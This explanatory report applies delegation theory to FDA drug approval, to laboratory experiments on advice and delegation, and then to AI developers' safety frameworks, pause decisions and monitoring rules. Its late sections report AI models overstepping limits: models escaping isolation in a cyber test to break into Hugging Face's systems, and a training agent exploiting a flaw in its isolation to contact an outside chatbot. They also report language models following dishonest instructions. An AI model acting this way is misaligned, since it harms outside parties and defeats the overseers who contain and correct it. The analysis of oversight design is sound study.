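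A regulator that always leaned towards caution would not have made this decision. The decision fits Carpenter's account better, since Alzheimer's patients had strong advocates and almost no treatments. It may also fit the calculations above, which support a more lenient standard for Alzheimer's disease. But those calculations concern how strong the evidence must be that a drug helps patients, and removing amyloid is not the same as slowing memory loss.

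### When the company pays for the evidence

In standard delegation models, the expert already knows the state or pays to learn it. The FDA instead depends on companies to run the trials, and a company can quit whenever it likes, so the agency's approval standard determines how much evidence it sees. In Henry and Ottaviani's model, evidence arrives gradually and everyone sees it. The company chooses how bad the evidence must get before it quits, and the agency chooses how good the evidence must get before it approves the drug.

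Suppose a drug has a 50 per cent chance of being good. A good drug is worth 1 to patients, and a harmful one costs them 4, so approval breaks even when the drug is 80 per cent likely to be good. The company earns 0.65 from approval in either case, and delay costs nothing apart from the research. If the company quits when the probability of a good drug falls to s and the agency approves when it reaches S, then

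chance of approval = (0.5 − s)/(S − s).

This follows because good and bad news must balance out on average. For research costs that take up about a fifth of the company's prize at the first two standards below, the model gives these results:

| Approval standard | Company quits at | Good drugs lost | Harmful drugs approved | Patients' average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
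| 93% | 31% | 43% | 4% | 0.20 |
| 97% | 41% | 70% | 1% | 0.13 |
| 99% | never starts | 100% | 0% | 0 |

A stricter standard makes the company quit sooner, because it needs more evidence to win approval. An agency that cares only about patients does best with a standard of about 93 per cent. It must commit to this standard in advance, because once the company meets it, the agency would like still more evidence, which the company pays for. A company that expected endless new demands would do no research. Henry and Ottaviani prove more generally that the agency should promise a more lenient standard than it would otherwise apply, and that both sides benefit from the promise.

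McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, shows that the agency should lower its standard when bad results are about to make the company quit, rather than keep it fixed. It should lower the standard just enough to keep the company going, and never raise it again. In the example, the agency would start at about 98 per cent, the strictest standard the company would accept. If bad results reduced the chance that the drug is good to 25 per cent, the standard would fall to about 88 per cent. Once the standard reached 80 per cent, the agency would let the company quit. Patients' average gain would rise from 0.20 to about 0.29. Drugs approved after long and disappointing research should therefore turn out to be bad more often than those approved quickly.

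McClellan suggests that the FDA does something like this when it lets companies run another trial after a failure. In 2018, after many Alzheimer's drugs had failed, the FDA proposed dropping one of the measures on which a trial had to succeed. This comparison is loose, because the failures involved different companies and drugs. The aducanumab decision fits less well, because a lower standard encourages research only if companies expect it beforehand, and Biogen had already finished its trials.

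McClellan finds that the agency may offer a fast track when the company privately knows how promising its drug is. A confident company starts with a lower standard for approval, but if its results are poor, it leaves the track and faces a higher one. A company with a weaker drug expects to be removed from the track, so it has less reason to pretend its drug is promising. The FDA's faster programmes are similar, since a drug can lose its place if trial results are poor. McClellan also shows that higher research costs can help the agency discourage this pretence, because companies with poor drugs are less willing to pay them.

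### When a tougher regulator serves society better

Society also cares about the cost of research, and treats the drug's price as a transfer from patients to the company. Suppose the company can apply only once, and whoever judges the application can't commit to a standard beforehand. A judge who shares society's aims will accept any drug that is at least 80 per cent likely to be good. The company therefore stops its research at exactly 80 per cent, where approval is worth nothing to society on average, so society gets no benefit from the roughly 0.14 spent on research.

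If doctors now decide on behalf of patients, who must pay the price of 0.65, they accept the drug only if it is at least 93 per cent likely to be good, so the company has to produce better evidence. The research costs about the same, but society now gains 0.05 overall. The doctors are stricter than society would be once the evidence is in, and that makes the company do more useful research. Henry and Ottaviani suggest this as a reason American drug regulation once relied on the medical profession, since a government agency that shared society's aims but couldn't demand more research would have been too easy to satisfy.

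Like Rogoff's banker, the tougher judge is a substitute for commitment. A regulator that shared society's aims and could commit would choose a standard of about 94 or 95 per cent here and do slightly better than the doctors. This is stricter than the 93 per cent that is best for patients alone, because the higher standard discourages companies from spending too much on poor prospects. The FDA has been able to set standards in advance since 1962, and McClellan argues that it has good reason to keep to them because it deals with so many drugs. So the argument that a tough agency extracts better evidence is not enough to answer the FDA's critics.

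A strict evaluator can also leave society worse off. Henry and Ottaviani find that society does better when companies decide when to apply and get a single verdict than when a strict evaluator sets the standard for approval, if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough. The strict evaluator ignores companies' costs and profits, so they abandon too many good drugs and patients wait too long for the rest.

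### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The FDA has recently moved towards faster decisions. In January 2026 it published draft guidance on Bayesian trials, which combine new results with earlier evidence. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that such trials can need fewer patients or finish sooner, but companies must do more work beforehand to show that the design is reliable. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), the first approach the guidance proposes is to calibrate the trial to the usual limit on false approvals. The guidance does not set disease-by-disease standards like those Isakov and colleagues calculated.

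A larger change came in early 2026, when the agency's leaders said that one main trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5 per cent chance of passing each trial and an effective one has a 90 per cent chance, moving from two trials to one raises the ineffective drug's chance of approval from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 40, and the effective drug's from 81 to 90 per cent. Whether that is a good exchange depends on the disease and the strength of the supporting evidence. Requiring only one trial also makes research more attractive to companies, including those with weak drugs.

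In June 2025 the FDA also announced vouchers that aim to shorten the review of selected drugs from 10–12 months to one or two months. The disputed studies of deadlines compared decisions made under limits of six months or more, so they give little guidance on reviews this short.

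## Do people delegate and advise as the theory predicts?

Nobody outside the FDA can observe exactly what its reviewers know or how their aims differ from those of Congress, so the agency's record isn't a clean test of delegation theory. In a laboratory, experimenters can control both by telling only the expert the state and paying the expert and the principal by different formulas. People usually respond to bias in the direction the theory predicts, but experts reveal more than it predicts, and principals often keep decisions when they would earn more by delegating them.

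### Advice reveals more than predicted

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran an early test with four states and four actions. They found that as senders' and receivers' aims diverged, messages became less informative and receivers matched the action to the state less often. The fall in matching was weak between neighbouring levels of disagreement and clearer between distant ones.

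Cai and Wang (2003), in *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, note that receivers in that game were often indifferent between two actions, which makes it hard to tell honest advice from empty talk. They designed a sharper test with 92 subjects, mostly undergraduates in Los Angeles. In factory terms, the right budget was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 million euros, and the sender wanted a budget that was higher by a fixed amount. The receiver could choose any whole number of millions from 1 to 9, and earned 110 points minus a penalty that grew with the distance from the right budget. No two subjects were paired more than once.

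| Sender's bias (millions) | Correlation of message with state: predicted | Observed | Receiver's points: predicted | Observed | If the sender had decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 110.0 | 101.8 | at least 102 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 95.4 | 93.5 | 102.0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 87.4 | 83.7 | 88.9 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 71.6 | 65.8 | 62.9 |

The predictions come from the most informative equilibrium. The last column is calculated from the payoff formula, assuming that a sender with authority always takes his or her own best action.

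At a bias of 4 million, the theory predicts that messages contain no information. They did contain some, but receivers trusted them too much and averaged 65.8 points, when ignoring every message and always choosing 5 million would have averaged 71.6. Senders gained roughly what receivers lost. Delegation would still have beaten advice at biases of 1.2 and 2 million. At 4 million it would have done worse than advice, but delegation with a cap of 6 million would have earned the receiver about 73 points.

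Play didn't move towards the equilibrium even in a session of 31 rounds. Giving senders noisy information made no noticeable difference, so receivers were probably not just deferring to an expert. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found similar over-communication in Taiwan, though play came closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with three states. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* (2025) describes the same pattern across 25 years of experiments. Less information gets through as aims diverge, but senders mostly just add something to the true number, and the intervals predicted by Crawford and Sobel's theory hardly ever appear.

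### Why people reveal so much

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A slightly more strategic sender expects to be believed and so names their own favourite action. A receiver who expects this subtracts the bias, a sender who expects the subtraction adds the bias twice, and so on. Most of these messages still contain information because they depend on the state.

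Cai and Wang's data give some evidence of this. When the bias was 4 million and the message was "5 million", the right budget was 1 million in 44 per cent of cases, as it would be if the sender was naming the budget they preferred. In another 29 per cent, the message was true and the right budget was 5 million. Cai and Wang could assign about three-quarters of their subjects to one of these levels of reasoning. However, a model in which people understand each other correctly but make random mistakes also fits the data fairly well, so the experiment doesn't settle which account is right.

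Another explanation is that some people dislike lying. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, measured this dislike directly in an experiment with 466 subjects in Amsterdam. Each adviser saw a number from 1 to 6 and earned more for reporting a higher one. Of 233 advisers, 34 per cent always told the truth and 39 per cent always reported 6.

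The same advisers were much less scrupulous in the main game, where a worker advised a manager on which of three projects to choose. In three of the four possible states, both wanted the same project. In the fourth, the manager wanted project A, the worker wanted project C, and B was a compromise. Workers were nearly always honest when both wanted the same project. When they wanted different ones, workers admitted the conflict or declined to advise in only 2 to 12 per cent of cases, depending on how likely a conflict was.

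The wording of advice also mattered. In sessions where a conflict had a 40 per cent chance, workers who could only make factual claims were open about the conflict 16 per cent of the time, compared with 2.5 per cent for workers who could only recommend a project. A principal may therefore learn slightly more by asking an expert for facts than by asking for a recommendation.

A few trusting managers can also give strategic workers a reason to be honest. These managers believe whatever they hear, so a worker gains by telling the truth whenever the two sides' interests align. More sceptical managers can then learn from the message too.

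### Reluctance to hand over the decision

Lai and Lim (2012), in *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, let principals choose between delegating fully and taking advice. In one game, delegation was worse for the principal than even useless advice, and principals almost always kept control. In another, delegation was better, and more principals chose it, but many still kept control. Lai and Lim suggest that these principals expected agents to be fairly honest, an expectation that other experiments support.

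In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2012) found a reluctance to delegate that such expectations can't explain. Their 504 subjects, mostly students in Zurich, played a game in which a principal and an agent searched 35 face-down cards. One card paid the principal the most, 40 points, another was best for the agent, and the rest paid nothing. Each side chose how much to spend on searching, and whoever had authority picked the card. Agents search harder when they have authority, so a principal should delegate if the agent's best card pays the principal nearly as much as his or her own.

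When the agent's favourite option gave the principal only 20 points, the theory predicted no delegation, but principals delegated in about 15 per cent of cases. When it gave the principal 35 points, the theory predicted that everyone would delegate. Principals delegated in only 36 per cent of cases in one version and 43 per cent in a second, where the agent had more to gain from authority. Those who delegated earned 30 per cent more than those who kept control in the first version and 45 per cent more in the second.

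Pessimism about agents doesn't explain why principals delegated too little. Fehr and colleagues asked principals how hard they expected agents to search. Given those expectations, delegating would have been more profitable in 68 per cent of the cases where principals kept control in the first version of the experiment, and in 92 per cent in the second. Practice helped only partly. Principals delegated 56 per cent of the time in the second half of 50-round sessions that offered a larger reward for delegating.

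Principals seem to dislike being overruled. When a principal delegates and the agent picks the agent's own favourite, the principal earns the same whether or not the principal's own search succeeded. But principals whose search had succeeded, and who therefore knew that the agent had passed over a better card for them, were less likely to delegate in the next round.

Authority also affected effort more than the theory predicts. People in control searched too hard, while 30 to 50 per cent of those without control didn't search at all, even though a little searching was almost always worthwhile. Giving experts discretion to motivate them to learn may therefore be more beneficial than Ball and Gao's argument implies.

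Risk and regret could also have influenced these choices. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated the value of control from the value of the money it brings. They found the point where each principal was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. Each option amounted to a gamble with known odds, and the principal later put a price on both gambles with no mention of authority. If someone was indifferent in the game but priced the delegation gamble at 24 and the control gamble at 20, the right to decide was worth 4 to that person. A large majority of subjects put a positive value on the right to decide.

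In a 2014 experiment, David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let people bet on their own answer to a quiz question or on a partner's. The average participant was willing to give up 8 to 15 per cent of expected earnings to stay in control. *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) examined why people in France and Japan value control. In both countries, the wish to rely on oneself had a significant effect, but the desires for power over others and for independence from them did not.

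### How tightly people limit an expert

Most delegation experiments offer only full control or none, so direct tests of interval delegation are scarce. The experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof comes closest, because managers could choose which of the three projects to permit. The best number to permit depends on how likely a conflict is:

| Chance of a conflict | Best number of projects to permit | Average number permitted | Managers who permitted the best number |
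|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 2.6 | 66% |
| 40% | 2 | 1.9 | 64% |
| 60% | 1 | 1.7 | 42% |

Managers tightened their limits as conflict became more likely, which supports the ally principle, but they didn't tighten them enough. At a 60 per cent chance of conflict, a manager facing a self-interested worker would earn about 83 points by permitting only project A and 73 by permitting A and B.

When managers could choose between advice and delegation, they kept the decision in 63 to 71 per cent of cases. Advice can be as good as delegation in this game, so this isn't clear evidence of a mistake. Being able to set limits made managers more willing to delegate. At a 40 per cent chance of conflict, 35 per cent delegated when they could restrict the worker and 15 per cent when they had to permit everything. At a 60 per cent chance, the figures were 29 and 6 per cent.

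Workers rarely retaliated against restrictions. In one state, a ban on project C hurt both the manager and the worker. The worker could then punish the manager by choosing A instead of B, though this also left the worker somewhat worse off. At most 10 per cent did so.

The experiment has only three projects, so it can't show whether people would find the best cap on a continuous range or know when to leave a gap. The best cap might be hard to learn from experience, because a principal would hardly notice the small extra loss from a slightly wrong cap among ordinary market fluctuations.

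### Two experts who disagree

Battaglini, Lai and colleagues (2017), in *The Informational Theory of Legislative Committees*, tested Gilligan and Krehbiel's theory with 320 students in Hong Kong, and ran further checks with 233 more. They used the standard example on a scale from 0 to 100. Some receivers heard one expert and others heard two with opposite biases. The receiver could choose any action under the open rule, but only one expert's proposal or a status quo of 50 under the closed rule, after also hearing from the other expert. On the report's usual scale from 0 to 1, the receiver's average losses were:

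| Arrangement | b = 0.1: predicted | Observed | b = 0.2: predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One expert, open rule | 0.031 | 0.013 | 0.061 | 0.038 |
| Two experts, open rule | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.043 | 0.031 |
| Two experts, closed rule | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.037 |

The predictions for two experts come from Gilligan and Krehbiel. Advice from one expert worked much better than predicted. Full delegation would have given a loss of about 0.009 at the lower bias and 0.035 at the higher one, since no action could exceed 100. Delegation would therefore still have been better than advice from one expert, but by much less than the theory implies. Receivers also did better than in Cai and Wang's experiment, perhaps because they kept the same role for 30 rounds and could learn how much to discount the advice.

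Two experts with opposite biases exaggerated a lot. At the higher bias, their favourite actions were at most 40 points apart, but their messages were on average 75 points apart. Receivers who heard such contradictory advice often ignored it and chose 50, which Battaglini and colleagues call the confusion effect. A second expert still reduced the average loss by about 30 per cent at the lower bias and 20 per cent at the higher one. Neither reduction was statistically significant, but with only four independent groups for each arrangement, the test could easily have missed a real benefit. In the earlier experiment by Lai, Lim and Wang, where the decision had more than one dimension, a second expert clearly helped.

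The closed rule did worse than the theory predicts. Gilligan and Krehbiel's model predicts that receivers do better under the closed rule at the higher bias, because it should encourage the proposer to reveal more. Receivers instead did slightly better under the open rule, though the difference could be due to chance. Proposers mostly used their power to ask for what they wanted, and at the lower bias the outcome was the proposer's favourite action about 60 per cent of the time.

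### When the delegate is an AI system

Delegation can also change what the principal asks for. Nils Köbis, Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, paid people more for reporting higher die rolls. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. Only 12 to 16 per cent were honest when they could instead give a machine a goal between accuracy and profit. Language models also followed openly dishonest instructions more often than human agents did.

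This experiment doesn't test delegation theory directly, because the machine had no private information and no aims that conflicted with the person's. But it challenges the theory's assumption that the principal wants the same thing no matter who carries out the decision. It also suggests caution in applying the results on human advice to AI advisers, because a principal can count on extra honesty only if the adviser shares the human dislike of lying or the human limits on strategic reasoning.

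### What students can show about boards and regulators

The stakes in these experiments were small. Battaglini and colleagues' subjects earned about 16 US dollars for an hour and a half, and those in Zurich about 35 dollars for an hour. The small stakes probably matter most for honesty, because a student may give up a few cents to avoid lying, but a manager whose career depends on a project has far more to gain from a lie. Cai and Wang got similar results when they changed how sharply payoffs fell with each miss, but the sums were still small.

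Real advisers also have reputations to protect, whereas most of these subjects dealt anonymously with changing partners, so advice to a board could be more honest than advice in the laboratory. Battaglini and colleagues found similar main patterns in further checks where some groups stayed together for the whole session. But a session lasts about an hour and a half, while a finance director may advise the same board for years.

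The reluctance to delegate may be stronger outside the laboratory. The principals in Fehr and colleagues' experiment needed many rounds to become more willing to delegate, and a board that considers one large merger in a decade gets no such practice. Officials may also keep a decision because the public would blame them for a delegate's mistake, or hand it over so that the delegate takes the blame. Boards also decide as groups, unlike the laboratory subjects.

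The direction of people's responses is more likely than the size to hold outside the laboratory. In experiments in Los Angeles, Hong Kong and Amsterdam, run under quite different rules, advice became less informative as the aims of the adviser and the decision-maker diverged. A regulator could reasonably expect less informative advice from companies whose aims are further from its own, but it shouldn't use the laboratory figures to decide how much to trust them.

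## How much discretion do AI safety decision-makers have, and how much should they have?

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable AI systems, largely decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to train or release. Their published safety frameworks work like delegation sets, because they determine who may approve a model, who may stop it and on what evidence. Several companies rewrote these rules in 2026 and made some expensive decisions under them.

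### Who delegates to whom

The public, through its laws, lets each company develop models within limits. The company's board leaves most decisions to the chief executive, who relies on safety staff to test the models and interpret the results.

| Principal → agent | What the agent knows better | Likely bias | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public → company | What the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Towards release, because the company earns the revenue but bears only part of any harm | Train and release models under rules it mostly writes itself |
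| Board or trust → chief executive | Current test results, rivals' progress, finances | Towards speed, when investors and rivals press for it | Approve most plans, with some exceptions |
| Chief executive → safety staff | Details of tests and incidents | Unclear: they may have chosen the job out of concern about the risks, but many own shares | Recommend for or against release, and halt some training runs |

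The biases in this table are inferred from incentives because nobody has measured them. If they are correct, a safety officer whom the chief executive finds too cautious may want exactly what the public wants.

### What the law leaves open

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice, which they can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, also commit to deciding what level of risk is acceptable and to holding back models that exceed it. Neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what level of risk is acceptable.

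OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy both sets of rules, shows how much room this leaves. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level, but gives no probability for that level. It says most of its tiers for loss of control are exploratory, as is its approach to AI systems that manipulate people.

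The law therefore lets the agent, here the company, choose its own delegation set. Unlike the expert in Kováč and Krähmer's model, the company also designs the menu it chooses from, and the law mainly requires it to publish the result. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, December 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks between 8 and 35 per cent. The companies generally set no numerical limit on risk and named no capability level at which they would pause.

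Governments can also intervene case by case. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the Trump administration asked OpenAI in June 2026 to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with customers approved one at a time. That is a much tighter limit than either set of rules imposes, but companies can't plan for a request that comes just before a launch.

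### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. Its original policy required matching safeguards for any model that reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. If the company couldn't put those safeguards in place, it was to pause. The policy therefore capped capability, and the cap rose as the safeguards improved.

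The cap had an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. The first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed them if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Many readers still took the promise to pause as binding, and according to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not correct them.

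Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first group includes keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse. The second includes making a strong argument that a model will not cause a catastrophe and having security strong enough to stop most states from stealing a model. In place of the promise to pause, Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks.

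The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff who oversees the policy, approve each report and the plans that depend on it. Version 3.0 of the policy has no rule for when they disagree. The policy is strictest when the case for going ahead rests largely on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, which is the argument a biased company would find most convenient. The two then also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose its directors.

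The Trust has less power over the rules themselves. The chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. According to Anthropic's page of policy updates, version 3.2, in April 2026, let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.0 required an outside review only if a report both covered a model that could greatly accelerate research and left out important information. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, starting at about the time the board receives the report. The executives have already approved the report by then, so the review works as an audit rather than a veto.

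Anthropic still makes some promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. It will delay a highly capable model until it can show that the risk is contained if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its relevant rivals have contained the risk and it has not yet matched them. If the evidence about rivals is unclear, neither promise applies and the company may proceed. This puts the burden of proof on delay, although in the theory it belongs on the dangerous action when losses are unequal.

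### Advice at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group has only an advisory role. It recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the leaders. That committee can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*.

When a decision has only two options, advice may work as well as delegation, because the outcome is the same whenever the principal follows the advice. But OpenAI's leaders have more than two options. They can also keep a model for internal use or offer its riskier abilities only to vetted specialists, as OpenAI does in its programmes for cyber defence and the life sciences. If the safety group expects leaders to turn a "no" into a limited release, it has a reason to overstate its concerns, and leaders have a reason to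 discount them. The theory predicts this problem, but no one has observed it at OpenAI. Leaders could address it by asking the safety group about each kind of release separately and committing in advance to follow its answers.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, the Safety Advisory Group has the final say when staff disagree about whether to make a safety incident public.

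Google DeepMind adopted a broadly similar framework within months of Anthropic's first one. In the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, reaching a "critical capability level" leads to a response plan, which internal councils approve. This arrangement too divides authority within the company and gives none to outsiders.

### How companies used their discretion in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation during a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave this incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. The other was early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical, the highest level of cyber capability in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models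 it planned to release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold.

OpenAI also changed who could stop a training run. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), monitoring tools now alert safety, security and research teams to worrying behaviour, and those teams must pause the run immediately if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

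On 20 September, an agent in training found a flaw in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. OpenAI has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. The control doesn't shorten the time people take to give the order, which may have caused much of the delay in September.

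Later that month, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short in safety tests. It had planned to release the model, a successor to Astra, in October. Researchers quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University added that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process.

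Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Version 3.1 of the policy, from April, had made explicit that the company may pause whenever it thinks fit.

These decisions show that companies will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety, but not how often a company went ahead when it should have stopped, because outsiders mostly hear about the halts. In a rare check in November, the independent evaluator METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much the company's AI progress was accelerating. A company biased towards going ahead would make this error, but so would an honest one that measured a fast-changing quantity badly.

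### Do costly thresholds go undeclared?

One of Anthropic's arguments for version 3.0 is that the old policy gave a company a reason to decide that its model had not crossed a threshold, because declaring it crossed would lead to very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public would then get a misleading picture of the risk.

Suppose a model that has crossed a threshold does 10 units of harm without new safeguards, and the company bears 4 of them. The safeguards cost the company 3 units and prevent all the harm. If p is the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, society wants the safeguards when 10p is above 3, which means p is above 30 per cent. The company wants them only when 4p is above 3, which means p is above 75 per cent. When p is between 30 and 75 per cent, the company stays silent when it should declare that the model has crossed the threshold.

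Now replace the safeguards with a cheaper requirement that costs 0.4 units and prevents half the harm. The company declares when 2p is above 0.4, so when p is above 20 per cent. If every value of p is equally likely, the average gains to society, after costs, are:

| Requirement | Who judges | Declared when p is above | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full safeguards | Company | 75% | 1.44 |
| Cheaper requirement | Company | 20% | 2.08 |
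| Full safeguards | Neutral judge | 30% | 2.45 |

Anthropic's argument is therefore sound in this example, as long as the less burdensome requirement still prevents more than about 37 per cent of the harm. A Risk Report that doesn't change what the company does would fail this test. Another possible remedy is to keep the strict requirement and let someone else judge whether it applies.

The evidence from real cases is mixed. In February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, while admitting that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and subjective. Crossing it would have obliged the company to make a full case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its safety policy replaced the threshold with one that is harder to reach. The argument about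 incentives predicts this sequence, but Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by the model without being obliged to.

OpenAI, on the other hand, did declare that a model had crossed a burdensome threshold. Its *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, designates Astra as its first model at the Critical level, which requires stronger safeguards. The incident at Hugging Face had by then made the danger hard to deny, so this decision may be a poor guide to what a company does when the evidence is private and unclear.

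Evidence about a model's risk is often unclear. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But passing these tests didn't establish that the risk was high, and longer laboratory studies ended only after more powerful models had appeared. In such cases Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution. OpenAI similarly reports having treated models as over a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they were. In the example, such a rule would lower the company's cutoff, but only if the company applied it against its own interest.

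### Testing the theory's advice

In delegation theory, if erring in one direction is more harmful, the agent's discretion should be limited only in that direction. Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules now have this form. Both companies can pause without permission, but training and release must pass reviews.

The same reasoning supports giving junior staff the power to halt a run. Suppose a needless halt wastes $1 million and an escape that nobody stops does $100 million of damage. Staff should halt whenever the chance of a real escape is above 1 per cent. Near that threshold, about 99 in 100 halts would be false alarms, so if a company counts false alarms against its staff, they will soon wait too long. OpenAI's 30-minute rule helps because it makes the halt automatic unless someone can justify continuing.

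OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes something similar for training as a whole. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and feedback. Stopping would become the default. Like the gap above the default when nobody knows the odds, this requirement should discourage weak requests to continue, but only if a weak case can fail. OpenAI calls a full safety case an aspiration, and its own staff would judge most safety cases.

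The case for a cautious delegate is stronger here than in most settings. Suppose releasing a safe model is worth 1 to the public and releasing an unsafe one costs 19, so the public would release a model if the chance that it is unsafe is below 5 per cent. A company that bears only 4 of the 19 would release below 20 per cent. A safety officer who exaggerates the harm, counting it as about 32, would release below 3 per cent. If the models' risks are spread evenly between 0 and 20 per cent, the public's average gains are:

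| Who decides | Releases when the risk is below | Average gain to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with the public's aims | 5% | 0.125 |
| Overcautious safety officer | 3% | 0.105 |
| Nobody may release anything | – | 0 |
| Company | 20% | −1.00 |

The overcautious officer does the public very little harm, and even a ban does far less harm than letting the company decide. This result depends on how risky the models are. If nearly all of them had a risk below 4 per cent, the company would release the same ones the public would, and the officer would block some good ones. Delegating to a cautious officer therefore makes most sense for the most capable models, which could plausibly pose a serious risk.

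Rogoff's argument adds another reason. A company may sincerely promise to pause, then prefer to go ahead once it has a finished model and a rival close behind. A more cautious officer can keep the promise, but only if the company can't easily replace that officer. Central bankers usually have more job security than the Responsible Scaling Officer. Version 3.0 gives the officer broad duties and protects people from retaliation for reporting violations, but it doesn't give the officer a fixed term or protection from dismissal.

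### If companies can rewrite the rules

The most basic objection is that a company's own framework isn't a real limit, because the company can change it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes a comment by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who claimed after version 3.0 came out that he had been right to call the policy empty. A critic in the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to.

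Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, replies in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that rigid promises also have drawbacks, because AI changes quickly and a rule that made sense in 2023 may not later. Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", not hard to change any policy. Williams and Freund, who had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, also conclude that it is better to be honest about constraints than to leave in place a promise the company won't keep.

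As in repeated delegation, a voluntary promise holds only while trust is worth more than the gain from breaking it. For an AI company, that gain grows as models become more valuable, so a promise to pause that was credible in 2023 can stop being credible without anyone having lied. This supports both Karnofsky's view that the old promise was in trouble and the critics' view that a voluntary promise is weakest when the stakes are highest.

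Outside enforcement would solve more of the problem than better drafting would. California's law already makes a company follow its published framework until it publishes a new one, which at least rules out unannounced exceptions. A law could also impose a waiting period before a weaker framework takes effect, so that a company couldn't loosen the rules for a model it had already built.

### If rivals keep going

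Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the company that paused would lose influence and the ability to do safety research.

Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe if a careful company leads and 10 per cent if a careless one does. A pause would let the careful company cut its own figure to 3 per cent but might cost it the lead. If q is the chance that it loses the lead, the pause lowers the overall risk only if

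3(1 − q) + 10q < 5,

which means that q must be below about 29 per cent. The argument against pausing is therefore valid when rivals are close and much more careless, and wrong when they are behind or likely to pause too. The difficulty is that the company estimates all these numbers itself, and it profits from concluding that rivals are close and careless.

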